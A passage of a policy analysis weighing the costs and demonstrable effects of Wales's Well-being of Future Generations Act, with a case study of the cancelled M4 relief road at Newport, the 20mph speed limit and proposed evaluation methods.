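Jones told the committee that the Commissioner's office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or about 5p for every £1,000. He called the sum "laughable" and proposed a law requiring every body under the Act to contribute at least 0.1% of its budget, which would raise about £30 million a year. An increase that large would need more justification than a comparison with total public spending, because an adviser's budget need not grow in line with the budgets of those it advises.

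Most of the Act's burden falls on the public bodies that comply with it, and their complaints to the committee were mainly about staff time. Denbighshire County Council said that local well-being assessments tend to repeat earlier ones because little changes in five years. The Welsh Local Government Association said that bodies meet the reporting requirements but people often ignore the reports. Natural Resources Wales said that effort is duplicated where the Act's planning cycle clashes with that of the Environment (Wales) Act. Public Health Wales asked whether the Act had made bodies think further ahead or had only given them more to report.

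The burden will grow for the Auditor General and the Commissioner because their reports are tied to Senedd terms, which have shortened from five years to four. Walker, the Commissioner, wants public services boards to carry out full assessments every ten years instead of every five. On this he agrees with the councils that complain about paperwork.

Nobody has shown whether the benefits justify these costs. The Auditor General has not assessed the Act's value for money and told the committee that doing so would be difficult, if not impossible. The Welsh Local Government Association said an assessment would involve comparing the cost of implementation with a Wales that had no Act, then valuing the savings and better services that resulted. Both steps are hard because so few decisions can be traced to the Act. Building Communities Trust, a charity, objected that short-term financial measures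 are the wrong way to judge a law about the long term. This is a fair warning about method, but the Act still needs some scrutiny.

Crompton's team was more willing than most witnesses to question legislating in this way. It told the committee that if the impact was limited, Wales should ask whether this was the right approach, given the "significant cost and capacity implications", but it wanted to keep the Act's aims in any case. Martin Peters, Audit Wales' head of law, was more optimistic. He said the bill had originally set out to strengthen governance arrangements that were barely developed before, a more modest aim than people remember.

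The committee reported general agreement that the Commissioner's office was good value, and Foundations for Tomorrow, an Australian non-profit group, praised its "remarkable global impact with modest resources". Much of the praise came from organisations that work with the office or share its aims, so it is better evidence that they find the office useful than that the public gets a good return. The Institute of Welsh Affairs asked for closer scrutiny of the office's spending and results, and suggested that Audit Wales or a Senedd committee carry it out. Such a review would be far easier than valuing the whole Act.

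### Who would change the law

The Labour government left these questions to its successor. Hutt saw no need for stronger enforcement, and her official confirmed that the government had not considered the options put to the committee. Hutt did accept that a future review could look at them. The committee asked the next government for a rapid review, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election. In May 2026, *Senedd for Future Generations* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026) urged the new Senedd to prioritise a review.

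Politicians from different parties are dissatisfied with the Act. After the Cymer Afan ruling, Andrew RT Davies of the Welsh Conservatives said the reality of the law had "fallen well short of the rhetoric". Llyr Gruffydd of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, called the ruling "immensely disappointing" and suggested that the law might need amending. Another Plaid Cymru member, Sioned Williams, sat on the committee that proposed letting the Commissioner go to court. Plaid Cymru was in opposition on both occasions but has governed Wales since May 2026, so any new power to sue public bodies would now apply to its own ministers.

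## Which decisions the Act can be shown to have changed

The Act changed a decision only if the public body would have decided differently without it. A reference to the Act in a document does not prove this, because officials may have chosen the option for other reasons and added the reference afterwards. Peter Davies, a former Sustainable Development Commissioner, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that some bodies still comply through a separate process instead of basing their operational planning on the Act. The Act may also have influenced decisions that do not mention it, since an official who has worked under it for years may think further ahead.

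The Institute of Welsh Affairs, the Pembrokeshire Coast National Park Authority and the Welsh Language Commissioner agreed with Sophie Howe that causal links are hard to establish. Most big decisions have several causes, and the Act encourages things that many politicians and officials already wanted to do. It also overlaps with other Welsh laws, such as those on wildlife and on walking and cycling. The best evidence would be a record of what a public body planned before it considered the Act and why it then changed its plans.

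### The M4 relief road

The best-documented candidate for a decision the Act changed is the Welsh Government's refusal in June 2019 to build an M4 relief road at Newport. The government had proposed 23 kilometres of six-lane motorway south of the city, at an estimated cost of £1.57 billion in 2019 prices. This "black route" would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a marshland with rare invertebrates and water plants in its drainage ditches. John Griffiths, the Labour member for Newport East, told the Senedd that many people saw the decision as a major test of the Act.

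| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The government publishes its latest plan for the road |
| 2015 | The National Assembly passes the Act |
| March 2016 | Ministers publish the draft legal orders needed to build the road |
| April 2016 | The Act's main duties take effect |
| February 2017 to March 2018 | A public inquiry hears evidence on 83 days |
| September 2018 | The government receives the inspector's report, which backs the road |
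| April 2019 | The Cabinet decides that the cost is unacceptable |
| June 2019 | The First Minister refuses to make the orders |
| October 2026 | A new government announces a study of road options |

Caer Smyth, the Cardiff law lecturer, points out in her slides *'You can't legislate for a culture change'* that the Act arrived late in the scheme's life. Ministers had picked their route before the duties applied and then had to defend it under them. Howe objected to this. In her *Summary of Proof of Evidence* to the inquiry in February 2017, she wrote that the government should apply the five ways of working to both the proposal and the decision process, so that the scheme did as much as possible for every goal. She wanted evidence that the government had not simply added them to a finished scheme. In a *Follow up letter* that September, she told the inspector that, whatever her view of the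 road, she was writing about how to interpret the Act. She was blunter in public, accusing ministers of misinterpreting their own law, according to BBC News' *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner*.

*Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (Clark, 2018) reported that the government's closing submission called Howe's suggestions "wholly unwarranted". The government's lawyers argued that any development involves some balancing between the goals. The inspector, Bill Wadrup, concluded that the government had represented the Act's requirements fairly, and he recommended building the road. He accepted that it would do significant harm to the historic landscape of the Levels. But he thought the government's plans to create new habitat would leave the Levels larger and in better ecological condition "in the medium term", according to Senedd Research's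 *Black route blocked* (2019). Wadrup had therefore sided with the government over Howe on what the Act meant before Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, made his decision.

Smyth's fieldwork helps to explain why the Act had so little force at the inquiry. She took notes at 20 sessions, visited the site once and carried out 22 interviews for *'Tick the box and move on'* (2021). She found that the inquiry broke the environment into separate items, such as dormice or ditches, each with its own legal protection and plan for limiting the damage. Objectors struggled to raise the combined effect on the Levels, though the Act is supposed to make public bodies consider effects together. An official from Natural Resources Wales told her that the agency concentrated on very specific advice because older laws required it. The official had included something about the wider ecosystem in evidence but was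 "nervous of getting questioned on it", because nobody had tested the new legislation.

### What Drakeford gave as his reasons

Drakeford explained his refusal in a decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (2019). He gave two reasons and wrote that either would have been enough.

The first reason was that the Cabinet had decided on 29 April not to fund the road, because it would take too much money from other capital projects. Drakeford did not dispute the inspector's finding that the road was probably good value. But he reasoned that it would bring no benefits if it was not built, while the orders would leave landowners uncertain for years about whether their land would be compulsorily purchased.

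The second reason was the environment. Drakeford wrote that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he attached "greater weight than the Inspector did" to the damage. He singled out the protected sites on the Levels, their wildlife and the historic landscape.

The Act appears near the end, in a list of legal duties that he had checked. He concluded that refusing the road would not breach the Act, and that it did not oblige him to make orders for a road that would not be built. He was asking whether the Act might prevent a refusal, whereas its admirers might expect it to be an obstacle to approval. He also took into account the government's well-being objectives, which the Act had required it to set, but he did not say that they affected the result.

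Griffiths asked Drakeford about the Act in the chamber that afternoon. According to *Y Cyfarfod Llawn*, the Senedd's record of its full sessions, Drakeford said he had read Howe's evidence carefully and also the reply from the government's barrister. He did not think a development had to satisfy all seven goals equally, and he "did not dissent" from the inspector's view of the Act. So he cancelled the road that Howe opposed but agreed with the government's lawyers about the law. Howe called it a "brave decision" and said she was pleased that the government had considered future generations (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). Within weeks, she had arranged a meeting with the government about their "fundamental differences" over the legislation, according to *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019).

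### Could the Act have mattered anyway?

The environmental economist Calvin Jones has suggested that Drakeford may have avoided basing the refusal on the Act because he feared a judicial review. This is conjecture, and Jones had been a witness for the Gwent Wildlife Trust, which opposed the road (UK Human Rights Blog, *M4 Newport relief road scrapped*, 2019).

His theory has some logic. The government had spent the inquiry arguing that the road complied with the Act, and a refusal based on the Act would have given the road's supporters that argument to use in court. A government's decision that it cannot afford something is much harder to challenge. Lee Waters, a Labour member, had warned in 2017 that the final decision could face a legal challenge, according to BBC News' *M4 relief road could end up in courts, Labour AM says*. But Drakeford's answer in the chamber fits the simpler explanation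 that he did not think the Act settled the matter. The legal advice might show which explanation is right, but he refused to publish it.

The Act may also have helped to delay the decision. Drakeford's predecessor, Carwyn Jones, left it to him because officials had not finished the necessary checks, which included "careful consideration of the requirements" of the Act. The delay passed the decision to a leader less attached to the road. Labour had promised to build it in its 2016 manifesto, but Drakeford left it out of his leadership manifesto, the Denbighshire Free Press reported. However, officials also had to check the effects on protected habitats, allotments and common land, and any of these checks could have caused the delay.

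Years of argument about future generations may also have made Drakeford care more about the Levels, but other things could explain his concern. The government had just declared a climate emergency, and Drakeford publicly thanked the campaigners who had urged it to protect the wetland. The protected sites also had legal status under older legislation. Without the Act, the Cabinet would still have faced the same cost, which alone was enough to stop the road. The Act was part of the debate, but nobody has shown that it changed the outcome.

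### The road returns in 2026

The Conservatives kept asking for the road, and members of the Senedd voted down their latest attempt in June 2025, the Caerphilly Observer reported. On 6 October 2026 Mark Hooper, deputy minister for transport in the new Plaid Cymru government, announced an 18-month study of road improvements to tackle congestion around Newport, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road options*. Ministers ruled out the original route. Labour called for a relief road, although its own First Minister had cancelled the original one.

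Derek Walker, the current Commissioner, had that morning urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and pointed to the summer's extreme heat and wildfires, according to *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026).

Plaid Cymru's refusal to revive the black route is weak evidence that the Act binds later governments. Its leader in 2019, Adam Price, had already called the route "environmentally destructive and financially unjustifiable", in remarks published by Nation.Cymru. The party is keeping to a position it could have held without the Act. The study doesn't show that the Act has failed either, because ministers have not yet decided to build anything.

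The Act requires ministers to consider the long term and involve people before they choose. It does not ban roads or oblige a new government to follow an old one's judgement. Drakeford's reasons could also stop applying, since Wales might have more money to spend in 2028 and another minister could weigh the Levels differently. This time the Act applies from the start, so the study is a fairer test of it than the black route was.

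### The 20mph speed limit

In September 2023 Wales lowered the usual speed limit on built-up roads from 30mph to 20mph. Jones finds it hard to imagine this happening without the Act. The policy serves several of the Act's goals, since slower traffic should reduce injuries and make walking and cycling more attractive. Ministers also accepted political damage. More than 400,000 people signed a Senedd petition against the change, and the Act is supposed to help politicians withstand that kind of pressure.

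The 20mph limit can also be explained without the Act. Governments have lowered speed limits for decades to save lives, and fewer crashes benefit people living now. A plan for 20mph limits on all urban roads was already before the Senedd in June 2019, according to *First Minister Questions* (2019). Labour then made it a commitment for the term that began in 2021, and parties usually try to deliver the policies they campaign on. Spain lowered the limit on most of its urban streets to 30km/h, slightly under 20mph, in 2021, so a government does not need a Welsh-style Act to do this.

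Jones could still be right that the Act made Welsh ministers more willing to go first in the UK with a national default. To test that, a researcher would need the papers from around 2019 that record why ministers adopted the idea and what nearly put them off. Until those papers are available, his view is an informed opinion about what ministers would have done without the Act. The evidence is thinner than for the M4 decision, for which the minister had to publish his reasons.

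### Is Wales on track?

Results may be another way to judge the Act, since individual decisions are so hard to attribute to it. In 2025, Walker published his main progress report, with 50 recommendations. He told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that "we are not on track to achieve our seven well-being goals", though he thought public bodies were getting better at applying the Act. Carnegie UK's *Future wellbeing policy* (2026), which followed a discussion in Cardiff among people who have lived and worked with the Act, describes change as "more limited than many hoped".

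The national indicators measure conditions in Wales, not the effect of the Act. Greenhouse gas emissions, one of the indicators, have fallen since 2015, partly because Aberthaw, the last coal-fired power station in Wales, closed. Its owner was a private company, which the Act does not cover. Another indicator is income poverty. About three in ten Welsh children live in relative poverty, much as they did when the Act passed, but their families' incomes depend heavily on wages and on benefits that the UK government sets. It would be unfair to credit the Act with closing Aberthaw or to blame it for the lack of progress on child poverty.

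Trends alone can't show what the Act changed, because they might have been worse, or no different, without it. Some benefits may also take decades to measure. Better early support for a child in 2020, for example, may not show up in adult health figures until the 2050s.

Other policies with the same aims also make the Act's effects harder to identify. The Welsh Government recently announced that Wales would become a "Marmot Nation", committing itself to reducing health inequalities following principles set out by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot. Howe told the committee that these principles were already central to the Act, and that Wales could meet the commitment just by implementing the Act. If the health gap between rich and poor areas narrows in the 2030s, supporters of either policy could credit it for the change.

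### What researchers have studied so far

The Welsh Government has begun to consider a proper evaluation of the Act. In May 2025 Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, announced that a policy fellow funded by the Economic and Social Research Council had joined her officials to design one, and that it would probably take several years. By December, she told the committee, Adrian Kay had scoped a possible approach and government analysts were working out options and costs. Walker said he would have expected to be "much more closely involved". Ten years after the Act passed, the government had not committed to carrying out the evaluation, and it warned that it could not assume a future minister would want one.

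Most academic researchers have studied other questions. Smyth's study of the M4 inquiry is the most useful on how the Act works in practice, because she watched people use it and interviewed them. But it covers only one inquiry, held when the Act was new, into a scheme that predated it. Her later article, *Legislating for culture change* (2023), describes the Act as a "web of obligations" and uses original research to examine what limits its influence on planning. Carter and MacKillop (2023), in *Can we promote plural local pathways to sustainable development?*, examine how the Act has been implemented and whether it allows different local approaches. Stokes and Smyth analyse its legal and constitutional character, and argue that people who judge it only by whether courts can enforce it miss other kinds of influence.

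This work can explain why a duty had little effect in a particular setting, or how it might have had more. It does not estimate how many decisions would have gone differently without the Act, which would require a comparison.

### Comparisons that could work

Researchers could test the Act's effect using the eight bodies that ministers added in June 2024. They could compare how planning changed at these bodies after they joined with how it changed at bodies the Act already covered. Suppose the new bodies had costed the long-term effects of 20% of their major projects before joining and 50% two years later, while the older bodies went from 40% to 55%. The new bodies would have improved by 30 percentage points and the older ones by 15. If both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, joining the Act would account for the remaining 15 points.

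The comparison may well be unreliable, because eight bodies make a small sample, ministers chose them, and they may have prepared for the duties before these took effect. Some organisations also follow the Act without being bound by it. Witnesses told the committee that it had influenced universities, the Football Association of Wales and the Principality Building Society. If the new bodies had already adopted practices from those bound by the Act, the comparison would understate the Act's effect.

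Comparing Welsh councils with similar English ones would provide a much larger sample. Researchers could check whether the two groups' spending on prevention moved in step before 2016, then look for a gap afterwards. They would need a definition of prevention that works in both countries, which the accountancy body CIPFA and the Health Foundation are trying to develop. But a gap could have other causes, because much else has differed between Wales and England since 2016, including council funding and health policy. Finding no gap would be more informative, since it would suggest that the Act had not shifted budgets by much.

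Neither method would show whether the Act changed a particular decision. To test that, a public body could record its preferred option before and after its staff apply the five ways of working. If the invented council's officers recommended in September that the falls service close, but in November recommended keeping it after looking at the cost to the health board, the two papers would be fairly good evidence that the Act made a difference. Officers could cheat by deliberately writing a bad first version, so somebody independent would have to check a sample. The M4 study would be a good place to try this. Ministers could publish their initial options and explain whether cost, traffic or the needs of future generations ruled out each one they drop.
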